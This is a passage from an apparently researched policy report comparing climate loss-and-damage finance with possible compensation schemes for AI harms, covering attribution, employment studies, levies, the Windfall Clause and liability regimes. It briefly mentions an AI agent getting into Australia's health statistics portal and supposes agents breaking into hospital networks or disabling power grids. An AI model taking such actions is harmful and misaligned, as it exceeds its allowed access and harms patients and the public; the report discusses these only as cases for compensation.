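Journalists were sometimes less careful. In the Associated Press report *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery*, Arasu (2026) called warming "a key factor". Carbon Brief describes climate sceptics who made the opposite mistake, arguing that warming had played no part because the disaster began with a collapse of bedrock.

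The team had good reason not to calculate a FAR. *Climate change a 'likely contributing factor' in deadly Nepal floods* (Heath, 2026) quotes the analysis's estimate that rock avalanches of this size occur about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. The FAR would be 0.9 if the rate rose from once in 10,000 years before warming to once in 1,000 years now, but zero if it was once in 1,000 years all along. Both cases fit the published range, so a calculation would reveal almost nothing.

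Better data may not settle the cause. Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather wrote days after the flood, in Skeptical Science's *What we can and cannot say about climate change*, that a definitive attribution of the collapse "may never be possible". Scientists have long records of heatwaves and heavy rain but not of collapsing mountains. After a similar avalanche killed more than 200 people at Chamoli in India in 2021, researchers reconstructed the failure in detail but did not attribute it to climate change. Hausfather did not doubt the warming trend behind the event, though. Summers at the site have warmed by about 0.29°C per decade since 1940, and the four summers before 2026 were all among the five warmest on record.

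The size of the loss also depended on where people had built and how fast the flood moved. Villages and hydropower plants stood close together along narrow valleys, and the flood reached the border post 22 kilometres downstream within seven minutes, too fast for most warnings to help. Even if scientists knew exactly how much global warming had weakened the slope, they would still have to separate its share of the damage from the effect of building in those valleys.

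### Why the Fund can manage without a number

Nepal's government had asked the Fund for help before the analysis came out, arguing that climate change had contributed to the flood. In reply, the board's co-chairs thanked the government for offering preliminary assessments, satellite information and damage estimates, according to Onlinekhabar's *Loss and Damage Fund responds to Nepal’s request for emergency assistance*. By the time the board met in October, World Weather Attribution had found that climate change contributed to the flood by an unknown amount. The board provisionally reserved the maximum for a single request.

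Imperial College London's *Loss and Damage Fund* noted in 2023 that it was still undecided whether applicants would have to show a causal link. The governing instrument that the parties adopted at COP28 requires only a loose connection, since the Fund responds to loss and damage "associated with" the adverse effects of climate change. When dividing the money, the board is to consider countries' needs, the scale of an impact relative to a country's circumstances and the likely cost of recovery. None of these factors depends on how much of a loss warming caused.

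Some attribution scientists had recommended much the same. In *Event attribution is not ready for a major role*, King, Grose and colleagues (2023) argued that the method should play only a limited part in spending decisions for now. One reason is that scientists can't yet estimate the damage from extremes that occur together or in sequence, such as a drought followed by a heatwave. The researchers wanted funds to help poor countries recover from any extreme event in which climate change may have played a role, according to RNZ's *Compensating poorer countries for climate damage*.

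Noy, Wehner and colleagues (2023) took the opposite view in *Event attribution is ready to inform loss and damage negotiations*. Both groups include people who had worked with Perkins-Kirkpatrick on the misuse of FAR, so they agree on much of the science. Their titles also suggest that a compromise is possible, because a method can inform negotiations without deciding individual payments.

At the Fund's present size, knowing precisely how much of a loss was caused by warming would hardly matter. If warming explained just 1 percent of Nepal's 4.7 billion dollars in reconstruction costs, its share would be 47 million dollars, more than twice what the board set aside. The precise share would matter if countries wanted full compensation or if donors owed fixed shares of the damage, because without it nobody can calculate how much the Fund ought to pay.

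### The same links for AI

Carbon dioxide from all sources mixes in the atmosphere, so a tonne from a refinery in Texas has the same effect as a tonne from a power station in Germany. Scientists can therefore estimate an emitter's contribution to warming from its emissions. AI harms have no equivalent measure. One model might answer a billion harmless questions while another, with far fewer users, shuts down a payment system, so neither the number of users nor the amount of computing power would show which developer had caused more harm.

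But AI use leaves better records than carbon emissions do. A molecule of carbon dioxide can't be traced to its emitter, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can log who used it, when and for what, and count requests by country and customer. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so investigators often have few to consider. When an AI agent got into Australia's health statistics portal, working out OpenAI's share of the responsibility didn't require a simulation.

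The company that might have to pay usually holds these records, and Tran describes how such unequal access to evidence puts claimants at a disadvantage. Also, if someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computers, the developer has no logs of what it did.

It is also harder to work out what would have happened without AI. Climate scientists can remove emissions from a model and run it again because they know the physics. Economists have no comparable equations for a world without ChatGPT. They need a comparison group that AI affected less, but AI services reached much of the world within a few months. Interest rates and trade policy were also changing at the time.

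Gazprom's objection about coal would be even stronger for AI. Suppose a bank in Chicago replaces 1,000 call-centre workers in Manila with a system from developer A. Without A, the bank would have bought a slightly weaker system from developer B and replaced 950, so only 50 jobs would have been saved. Without B, none would have been saved, because the bank never bought from B. Without either developer, all 1,000 would have been saved. If each developer pays only for the losses that would not have happened without it, the two together pay for 5 percent of the loss.

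Individual contributions to climate losses are easier to add up than contributions to AI harms. Callahan and Mankin found that heat losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, with each 1% of all emissions since 1850 adding about $834 billion. For AI, a causal test might therefore link a loss to the industry as a whole but not to any single company.

Other companies also come between the developer and the loss. A developer trains the model, a second firm turns it into a customer-service product, and the bank decides to use it and cancel the contract. The job losses would not have happened without the bank's decision, but the bank could argue that they would not have happened without the model either.

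### Studies of AI and employment

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing jobs that it can largely do, which they call exposed, with jobs that it mostly can't. Suppose employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 90 while employment in other jobs falls from 100 to 97. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes:

$$(90 - 100) - (97 - 100) = -7$$

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession. It is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

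Three institutions published evidence of this kind in 2026, with mixed results. In August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. In October, France's central bank found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

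These findings conflict less than they seem to. The French study separates new hires from the total workforce. New hires are a small part of the workforce, so companies can recruit fewer young people for some time before headcount visibly shrinks. The Canadian result shows why the comparison group matters. Looking only at exposed jobs would have suggested that AI caused the whole fall in youth hiring, when part of it probably had another cause.

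A government can't work out from any of these results how many jobs its country has lost. The Stanford gap compares workers in exposed jobs with workers in other jobs, so it could appear without any increase in unemployment. Suppose each group starts with 200 young workers and 21 move from exposed jobs to the others. The groups end at 179 and 221, so the first is 19 percent smaller than the second, although everyone still has a job. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say in their paper's title that they found no widespread displacement.

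Job losses are also hard to trace in a country that exports office services, because the AI may be adopted abroad. If a bank in Chicago adopts AI and a job is lost in Manila, a study of Philippine companies' own use of AI would miss the cause. Revelio Labs' comparison of call centres with other office work in middle-income countries avoids this problem by looking at the exporting industry directly. But American pressure to bring call centres home also affects them more than other offices, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of that pressure to AI. A better study might compare the same exporters' sales to client countries that adopted AI early with their sales to those that adopted it late. That would require data on AI use by country and industry, which developers could supply if a fund or a government required it.

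### Which AI losses could meet a causal test

Losses from incidents are the most likely to be traceable. If an agent breaks into a hospital network, investigators can use logs to connect it to a developer or user, and the hospital can add up its repair bills and cancelled operations. A fund could reasonably ask for this proof if it also made developers keep logs and share them with investigators. Attacks with downloaded models would need a different rule, because the victim may be able to show that AI was involved but not who used it.

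A systemic shock would be partly traceable. Investigators might establish that AI agents disabled a power grid, but the damage would also depend on how well the operator had maintained the grid and whether hospitals had generators, much as the losses in Nepal depended on where people had built. A fund could require proof that AI triggered the shock and then pay according to need, without working out AI's exact share of the damage. The cause of a catastrophe-level loss might be just as clear, but proving it would not secure a payer who could cover the loss.

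A scheme that required proof of cause would reject nearly every claim for losses from AI disruption, including valid ones. With good data, economists may be able to show that AI has reduced employment in an occupation across many countries. They are unlikely to be able to show how much of one state's lost tax revenue AI caused, and even less likely to show which developer should pay.

A fund for disruption could instead pay when agreed indicators cross a threshold, as the islands proposed for sea-level rise in 1991. It might pay a state whose exports of office services had fallen by a fifth over three years while AI use in its main client countries had doubled. Some of that money would go to states whose exports fell for other reasons, such as a new American law, and some states that AI had harmed would miss the threshold. Sea level was a better indicator because a tide gauge measures the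 harm itself. Donors to a voluntary fund might accept such errors for the sake of a fast decision, but companies or states that had to pay would contest them.

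## Who would pay, and how much?

Whatever test a fund applies before it pays out, someone has to pay in. Arguments about who that should be mostly rest on three principles:

- The one who caused the harm pays. Climate negotiators call this "polluter pays".
- The one who gained pays, even if the gain involved no wrongdoing.
- The one who can afford it pays, whoever caused the harm.

When the factory's tank leaks and ruins the farmer's crop, the principles point to three different payers: the owner, who caused the loss; the customers, who gained from the factory's cheap products; and the richest family in the village, who could most easily help. For climate change, the principles point to overlapping groups of states, but the amounts owed differ greatly from one principle to another.

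### Dividing a climate bill of 100 billion dollars

Suppose the United States, the European Union, China and the six Gulf monarchies had to raise between them the 100 billion dollars a year that developing countries sought for the Fund in 2023. If $x_i$ is a party's figure on some measure, such as its emissions, its share in billions of dollars is

$$100 \times \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

The table gives each party's share, with the figure it is based on in brackets.

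| Principle and measure | United States | EU | China | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused it: CO2 since 1850 (billion tonnes) | 44 (542) | 25 (310) | 27 (336) | 3 (35) |
| Caused it: fossil CO2 in one year (billion tonnes) | 24 (5.0) | 11 (2.4) | 59 (12.3) | 6 (1.3) |
| Gained: crude oil output (million barrels a day) | 39 (13) | 1 (0.3) | 12 (4) | 48 (16) |
| Can afford it: GDP (trillion dollars) | 42 (31) | 29 (21) | 26 (19) | 3 (2.4) |
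| Can afford it: GDP above 10,000 dollars per person (trillion dollars) | 54 (27.6) | 32 (16.5) | 10 (4.9) | 4 (1.8) |

The American and Chinese totals since 1850 come from Carbon Brief's *World's biggest historic polluter* and include deforestation. The other inputs are rounded estimates, mostly for 2024 or 2025, before the war in Iran disrupted the oil trade. Counting only fossil fuels hardly changes the ratio between the two largest emitters. The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026) gives 435 billion tonnes for the United States and 285 billion for China.

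China's bill ranges from 10 to 59 billion dollars, and the Gulf's from 3 to 48 billion. The Gulf's highest figure depends on using oil production to measure gain. This measure is crude because it ignores coal, gas, drilling costs and everyone who got richer by burning cheap fuel. But any measure of what fuel sellers earned would raise the Gulf's share of the bill well above its share of emissions.

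The islands' 1991 formula gave equal weight to one year's emissions and one year's income. The islands meant it only for industrialised countries, so China would have paid nothing. If it also covered China and the Gulf today, China would owe 42 billion, the United States 33 billion, the EU 20 billion and the Gulf 5 billion. The largest bill would then go to a member of the developing countries' own bloc.

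### Who counts as a contributor

The convention's list of countries that must provide climate finance dates from 1992. China's cumulative emissions that year were 41 percent of the EU's. They reached 80 percent by 2015 and had overtaken the EU's by the end of 2023, according to Carbon Brief's *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*. These figures support the developed countries' demand for more contributors.

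China can fairly reply that it has emitted much less per person. Emissions since 1850, divided by today's population, come to about 1,600 tonnes for every American, 690 for every EU citizen and 240 for every Chinese citizen. Developing countries also worry that a debate over new donors would divide them and distract from what the existing donors owe. Bueno Rubial (2024), in *How to Make Loss and Damage Finance Fair for the Global South?*, advised them to keep the agreed donor base and negotiate as one bloc.

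The parties avoided choosing a principle when they agreed on compromise wording in 2023. They had been firmer in 2011, when the Green Climate Fund's rules stated that it "will receive financial inputs from developed country Parties". Climate Funds Update (2026) points out that the loss and damage Fund merely "is able to receive" money from a wide variety of sources.

The United Arab Emirates nevertheless pledged 100 million dollars on the day the parties put the Fund into operation. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE announces $100 million contribution to fund for climate impact response* (2023) quotes the foreign minister calling on "all countries in a position to do so" to give as a "symbol of solidarity". Gulf News reported that a Japanese delegate also asked for money from "countries that can do so". Both speakers appealed to ability to pay, and neither suggested that anyone had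 a duty to contribute.

### Pledges and payments

Climate Funds Update lists what each contributor had pledged and paid by February 2026. These are some of the main pledges, in millions of US dollars:

| Contributor | Pledged | Paid | Signed but unpaid | Not yet signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 108.9 | 0 | 0 | 118.0 |
| France | 108.9 | 53.1 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Germany | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0 | 0 |
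| United Arab Emirates | 100.0 | 15.0 | 85.0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 50.6 | 52.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 44.9 | 44.0 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 27.1 | 0 | 0 | 29.5 |
| United States | 17.5 | 17.6 | 0 | 0 |

The rows don't add up exactly because exchange rates moved after the pledges. Altogether, donors had paid 445 million of the 817 million dollars they had pledged, or 54 percent. Some of the delay was planned, because the Emirates, Australia and Sweden pay in yearly instalments, while Italy, the EU and Luxembourg had promised money without saying when it would come, according to e-mc2.gr's *Wealthy nations accused of delaying loss and damage fund with slow payments*. Italy still seems to have been the main problem in July 2026, because unsigned pledges then came to 196.6 million dollars and all the other donors that had not signed in February accounted for only about 100 million.

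Faster payment would not help much with the larger problem, which is that the Fund has too little money. In July 2025 Fiji's representative, Daniel Lund, called its holdings "lemonade stand money", about a quarter of the price of a coal-fired power plant. New pledges have also fallen, from 661 million dollars at COP28 to about 112 million in 2024 and 32 million in 2025. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) calculated that public pledges for climate finance of all kinds fell by more than 70 percent in 2026.

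### The American withdrawal

The United States has the largest bill in three of the table's five rows, and it has now left the Fund. It did so in stages:

- On 4 March 2025 its representative wrote that the American board member and alternate were stepping down with immediate effect and without replacement, according to The Star's *United States quits board of UN climate damage fund, letter shows* (2025).
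- The following Monday, the Treasury told reporters that the country had withdrawn from the Fund itself, as Newsday reported.
- In November 2025 the government sent no delegation to COP30, and in January 2026 its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect, according to Scientific American.
- On 27 February 2026 it notified the UN that it was leaving the 1992 convention. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the UN's official notice, United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

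The United States remains a party to the convention until February. After that, the 2023 sentence urging "developed country Parties" to pay will no longer apply to it. According to Carbon Brief, no other country has ever announced that it would leave the convention.

The exit cost the Fund almost nothing directly, because the United States had pledged only 17.5 million dollars and had already paid. It matters more for any plan to share a large bill. If the remaining three parties divided the 100 billion dollars by emissions since 1850, the EU's part would rise from 25 to 46 billion and China's from 27 to 49 billion. Each would have a strong reason to refuse, since it would be paying the share of a richer country with a longer record of emissions. Article 25 of the convention lets any party leave a year after giving notice, so even a binding formula would have applied to the United States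 only while it chose to remain a party.

### "Urging", "encouraging" and silence

The remaining developed countries have resisted even mild wording about their contributions. The draft fundraising strategy at the board's July 2026 meeting referred to "encouraging" new contributions. Saudi Arabia, supported by other developing countries, wanted to change this to "urging". Hong reports that developed countries opposed the change, although the parties had used the stronger verb in 2023.

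The choice between "urge" and "encourage" affected who was supposed to pay. In 2023 the parties had urged only developed countries to contribute, so a board that merely encouraged contributions would treat France and Saudi Arabia alike. Saudi Arabia therefore had an interest in "urge", which kept attention on the older donors. It got the word it wanted, and the adopted strategy refers to "urging new contributions" in line with the 2023 decision. According to Palmuu, the members also dropped a phrase from an earlier draft about seeking money from public, private and "innovative" sources.

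Developing countries lost the next round, at COP31 in November. The least developed countries wanted the parties to call on developed countries for "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". A weaker option named no payer and recognised only "the importance of adequate and predictable resources". The Arab Group asked for a reference to the 2023 paragraph, but the EU and Canada opposed it, saying negotiators were supposed to be shortening the text. Switzerland wanted to mention all sources of funding. The parties adopted a decision without even the weaker sentence, and according to Hong, developing countries accepted it partly because the final texts appeared so late.

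At the wider summit, the EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the presidency's proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to fossil fuels and climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

### Money that would not depend on pledges

A levy could supply a fund without new appeals to donors every few years. In 2008, the least developed countries proposed a levy on international air tickets that would have raised an estimated 10 billion euros a year. A levy on fossil fuels could raise more. The world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). A charge of one dollar a tonne would therefore raise about 38 billion dollars, more than 40 times what donors have pledged to the Fund.

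*L&D Pilot Funding Arrangements* (Müller and Bakhtaoui, 2023) explains the political and legal reasons such ideas have stalled. Voters and finance ministries regard a levy collected by their own government as the nation's money, so spending it on foreigners has to compete with spending it on schools and hospitals. If an international body collects the levy instead, finance ministries see a threat to their exclusive right to tax. The climate convention may also lack the authority to impose such charges. The UN's aviation agency might have the power to tax air tickets but may not want to use it.

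Negotiators have got around these obstacles once. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could earn credits by paying for emission cuts in poor ones, and an adaptation fund received part of those credits. Negotiators called this a "share of proceeds" and described its main purpose as covering administrative costs, so nobody had to vote for a global tax. It also helped that the climate regime had created the credits itself, unlike airlines or coal mines, and could set conditions on them.

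Another proposal would tie contributions to national income. In *How to Equitably Scale Up Finance for the Loss and Damage Fund*, Aggarwal and Manimaran (2025) scored 150 countries on 11 indicators of responsibility, wealth and vulnerability. They put 25 countries in a "Most Responsible" group and proposed that each pay at least 0.08 percent of its GDP a year. This would raise about 60 billion dollars, including 22 billion from the United States and 14.7 billion from the EU, but that is only about 15 percent of the 400 billion dollars a year that developing countries say they need.

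Collecting this money would need no new tax, but parliaments would have to vote for it every year. Most rich countries have never met the long-standing UN target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid. The American exit alone would remove more than a third of the 60 billion. Governments that fought over the word "urging" are also unlikely to accept a fixed percentage soon.

### The three principles applied to AI

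The leading AI developers are mainly in the United States and China, so if those who caused the harm had to pay, most of the money would come from those two countries. But the developers' customers also contribute to the losses, as the bank in Chicago did when it replaced its call-centre workers in Manila with AI.

The gains are spread among more parties than the causes are. Suppose the bank paid $40 million a year for the call centre and now pays $24 million for the AI service, a saving of 40 percent, which is within the range the head of TaskUs expects. Manila loses $40 million of revenue and the bank saves $16 million. The developer and its partners receive $24 million, but they have to pay for computing and staff, so their profit may be much smaller than the bank's saving. If those who gain should pay, the bank and its customers owe at least as much as the developer.

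Basing contributions on ability to pay would include rich countries that host few leading developers, such as most EU members, and spare poor countries whose people use AI every day. It is probably the fairest basis for a solidarity payment, but it isn't specific to AI. A state that accepted it could increase its general aid budget instead, and exporting countries would then compete with every other cause for that money.

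### What a 1 percent levy would raise

AI revenue figures are hard to compare because some companies multiply their latest month's revenue by twelve, and large cloud companies combine AI revenue with revenue from other services. If we assume a round 100 billion dollars for the leading developers' combined yearly revenue, a 1 percent levy would raise 1 billion dollars a year. That would cover the 0.85 billion dollars of income that the state in the earlier worked example lost when AI replaced a tenth of its outsourcing industry.

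It would cover only one such country, though. To cover a loss $L$, a levy at rate $t$ must apply to revenue of $R = L/t$.

| Loss to cover | Amount per year (billion dollars) | AI revenue needed at 1% (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tax, a tenth of the industry | 0.128 | 12.8 |
| Lost income, a tenth of the industry | 0.85 | 85 |
| A tenth of the Philippine industry's 2025 revenue | 4 | 400 |
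| Lost income, half the industry | 4.25 | 425 |

A $1 billion fund that replaced only lost tax revenue could help seven or eight countries of this size. Their governments could keep paying teachers and nurses, but the former call-centre workers would get nothing directly.

A 1 percent levy on the 24 million dollars that the bank pays under the Chicago contract would raise 240,000 dollars, or 0.6 percent of what Manila lost. The levy works only if most AI revenue comes from uses that displace no exports, so that payments on that revenue can cover the few countries with large losses. It becomes less adequate as more AI revenue comes from replacing foreign workers.

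### Revenue or computing power?

A levy on revenue is simple to calculate for a company that sells only AI, but harder for one that adds AI to a search engine or office software at no extra charge. It also misses models that anyone can download, since users can run them without paying the developer. A company can owe the levy even in a year when it makes a loss, and it can pass the cost on to its customers, including those in the countries the fund is supposed to help.

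A levy on computing power would cover downloaded models too, because they also need chips to run. Governments could charge data centres by capacity or add a fee when a manufacturer sells an advanced chip. The nuclear treaty from which the islands took their formula does something similar, basing a state's share partly on its reactors' thermal power. But reactor power is at least somewhat related to the damage an accident could do, whereas a data centre searching for new medicines may use as much computing power as one answering customers' calls. Owners could also build their next data centre in a country that doesn't collect the levy.

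Revenue is a better basis than computing power for contributions to a fund that covers AI disruption, because it at least follows the sale of services. Computing power might suit a fund for rare accidents, where the concern is how much dangerous capability a state hosts.

### The Windfall Clause and other ways to share profits

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, proposed a different arrangement in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to world economic output. Signing early should be cheap because no company knows whether it will earn such profits, and the promise might win the company goodwill.

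Suppose a company promises to pay 1 percent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of any profit above that. World output is roughly 120 trillion dollars, so payments start at a profit of 120 billion. A company with a profit of 200 billion dollars would pay 1 percent of 80 billion, or 0.8 billion, slightly less than the loss of the one country in the worked example. With a profit of 2.4 trillion, it would pay about 251 billion. The clause is thus designed for a world in which a few companies earn a noticeable share of all income, and it would do little for a country that loses a tenth of its call-centre contracts before then.

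Enforcement is the main weakness. A company that earned trillions could afford to fight the contract in court, move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or lobby to change the law. OpenAI has already dropped a similar promise, before any windfall arrived. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, of which the nonprofit received about a quarter. The nonprofit may still end up with a great deal of money.

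Most of the more recent proposals would spend the money in the country that raises it. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models to redistribute. At that rate, 100 billion dollars of revenue would yield 3 billion. If the American government collected the tax, it would presumably spend the money on Americans who had lost their jobs. The UN suggested voluntary donations from technology platforms in 2025. These would cross borders, but they would pay for skills and computing power rather than losses.

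### Digital services taxes

Countries with many users can tax foreign technology companies without asking the companies' home governments. France introduced a 3 percent digital services tax in 2019, and Britain introduced a 2 percent tax in 2020. Both countries tax large platforms on revenue connected to local users, wherever the companies are based. A government could apply the same method to AI subscriptions.

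The United States regards these taxes as discrimination against its companies. During Trump's first term, it prepared tariffs on French goods but later suspended them. In February 2025, Trump told his trade officials to consider reopening such cases. That June, he broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent tax. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax.

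These taxes also raise money in the wrong places for a compensation scheme. The revenue goes to the country where the customers are, but the Philippines loses contracts when customers in Chicago switch to AI. If Filipinos spent $500 million a year on foreign AI services, a 3 percent tax would raise $15 million, a small fraction of the loss. The United States, which did not suffer that loss, could collect far more from American buyers.

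### Few companies and two governments

An AI levy could start with far fewer payers than a climate levy, which has to reach oil wells, airlines and power stations all over the world. These might be perhaps a dozen developers, the cloud companies that run their models and the handful of manufacturers that make the most advanced chips. These companies already keep detailed accounts of what they sell. In August 2025 the US government arranged a levy on AI hardware with only two companies, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.

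The same example supports the opposite case, because the money was to go to the US Treasury. When most payers are in two countries, those two governments can decide whether anyone collects the money and who receives it. The climate Fund survived the American exit because other donors had promised 98 percent of its money. If American companies earned $75 billion of the $100 billion in AI revenue, an American refusal would cut what the 1 percent levy raises from $1 billion to $250 million. China would then have little reason to let its companies pay while their American rivals did not.

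Governments have tried to share technology companies' profits by treaty. The OECD drafted one that would let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profits according to where their customers are. It can take effect only if the states that have ratified it are home to at least 60 percent of the companies it covers. Nearly half of those companies are American, so the treaty can't take effect without the United States. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD's tax deal had no force in the United States. A treaty on AI profits with a similar rule would give the United States an even stronger veto.

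Collection is therefore technically easier for AI than for carbon, but probably harder politically. A coalition of customer countries could avoid the veto by taxing AI sales at home and sending the proceeds to a fund, much as France does with a solidarity charge on air tickets. If European customers accounted for a fifth of the 100 billion dollars, a 1 percent charge would raise 200 million dollars a year, somewhat less than the yearly average of pledges to the climate Fund so far. The coalition would have to persuade its taxpayers to send that money abroad, and it would have to expect American tariffs in response.

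## Do other compensation schemes fit AI better?

The climate Fund can spend only what donors choose to give. States have also set up schemes that oblige someone to pay for losses from events such as oil spills and wars. The table compares six of them, with a separate row for the international nuclear conventions. Of the schemes in the table, only the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps workers after mass redundancies, deals with losses from lawful business decisions.

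| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who pays | Cap | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear liability (1957) | Harm to the public from a reactor accident | The operator's insurer, then all reactor owners | Just over $16 billion | About $71 million for Three Mile Island |
| European nuclear conventions (1960, 1963) | The same, across member states | The operator's insurer, then the host state, then all members | About €1.5 billion | Nothing for Chernobyl or Fukushima |
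| Space Liability Convention (1972) | Damage on the ground from a space object | The launching state | None | C$3 million for Cosmos 954 |
| Oil pollution funds (since 1978) | A tanker spill that pollutes a member state | The shipowner's insurer, then companies that receive oil | $270 million per spill, or $1 billion with extra cover | £823 million from the funds |
| UN Compensation Commission (1991) | Direct loss from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | Iraq, from its oil exports | A fixed share of oil revenue | $52.4 billion |
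| COVAX vaccine scheme (2021) | Death or permanent impairment after a COVAX vaccine | A levy on each dose, with insurance on top | A lump sum per victim | No total in WHO's overview |
| European Globalisation Adjustment Fund (2007) | Mass redundancies | The EU budget | About €35 million a year | Roughly €700 million approved |

### Insurance first, then the industry

In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because a single accident could ruin them and insurers would not cover the whole risk. As Tran recounts, Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. Reactor owners now provide most of the cover. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries 500 million dollars of private insurance, at an average premium of about 1.5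 million dollars a year. If an accident costs more than that 500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about 158 million dollars per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments "retrospective premiums" because owners pay them only after an accident.

For an accident that costs $L$ million dollars, where $L$ is more than 500, each reactor's share in millions is

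$$\min\left(158,\ \frac{L-500}{95}\right)$$

The owners would therefore pay about $47 million per reactor for a $5 billion accident. A surcharge of up to 5 percent brings the whole pool to just over $16 billion. If damages exceed that amount, Congress decides whether to provide more.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Nepal, by contrast, waited 57 days for the climate Fund's board to hold its special meeting.

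The European nuclear liability conventions, from which the small islands took their 1991 formula, make the operator liable whether or not it was at fault. Under a rule lawyers call channelling, victims claim only against the operator, even if a supplier made the faulty part. Tran gives the current layers of compensation as at least 700 million euros from private insurance, 500 million from the host state and 300 million from the member states together. But the two worst nuclear accidents, in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Japan in 2011, fell outside the system because neither country belonged to a nuclear liability convention at the time.

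The oil industry's scheme has been used far more. States created it after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England in 1967, as Marine Insight's *What is Fund Convention* notes. According to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit that rises with the ship's size, from about $6 million to $119 million. Ships carrying larger cargoes must be insured. If that money runs out, an international fund pays the rest, up to its own limit.

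The fund's money comes directly from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, so no parliament has to vote for a contribution. The levies for 2024 were about 4.2 pence per tonne in total, or roughly 0.01% of the price if oil costs £400 a tonne.

Contributors to the oil fund have paid 98 percent of what they owe, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), while donors to the climate Fund had paid 54 percent of their pledges by February 2026. Members of the oil fund also have a reason to cooperate, because it defers payment of a government's claims if the country is two years behind with its reports or contributions. It still pays private victims. By the end of 2025, the fund and the ship's insurer had paid 36,873 claims, most of them from the fishing industry, over the 2023 sinking of the tanker *Princess Empress* off the Philippines.

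### When a state owes the money

Under the Space Liability Convention, a state must compensate others for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. The United States wanted a limit on payments for nuclear damage, but the negotiators set none, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canada asked for just over 6 million Canadian dollars. According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, this covered only the extra costs of the search and clean-up, not the wages Canada would have paid its staff anyway. After negotiations, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay 3 million, without expressly acknowledging liability. The payment was "in full and final settlement", according to the protocol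 reproduced in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*.

Canada had about as strong a legal position as a state can have, with a treaty, strict liability and radioactive debris of known origin, but it received only half of what it asked for. The treaty provides for a claims commission, but its awards are binding only if both sides have agreed to that, so Canada could not have forced the Soviet Union to pay.

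After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council affirmed in 1991 that Iraq was liable for all direct losses and forced it to pay compensation from a share of its oil exports. The share started at a maximum of 30 percent and fell to 25 percent in 2000 and 5 percent in 2003. Payments stopped for three years while Iraq fought the Islamic State, and Iraq made the last one in January 2022. The final report of the United Nations Compensation Commission, published with its *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022), records almost 2.7 million claims with a stated value of 352 billion dollars. The Commission awarded about 15 percent of that amount.

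The UN Compensation Commission could handle so many claims because it did not hold a trial for each. Anyone who had fled Iraq or Kuwait because of the invasion could receive $2,500, or $5,000 for a family. An AI fund could use similar fixed sums after a large cyberattack. But it could not raise money as the Commission did, through a Security Council resolution, because the United States and China can each veto one.

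### Paying without looking for a wrongdoer

No-fault schemes pay victims without proof that anyone acted wrongly. *The Ebola Vaccine, Iatrogenic Injuries, and Legal Liability* describes how lawsuits in the 1980s led some American vaccine makers to stop production and caused shortages. From 1988, a federal scheme funded by a vaccine tax compensated people whose injuries were on an official list.

COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines, set up a similar scheme for 92 poorer economies. WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program* limits compensation to death or permanent impairment. The lump sum depends on the severity of the harm and the country's GDP per person, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS*, so the same injury brings a smaller payment in a poorer country. WHO says a small levy on each dose funds the scheme, while Gavi's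 *The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme* says donors fund it. Both can be true, since donors also paid for most of the doses.

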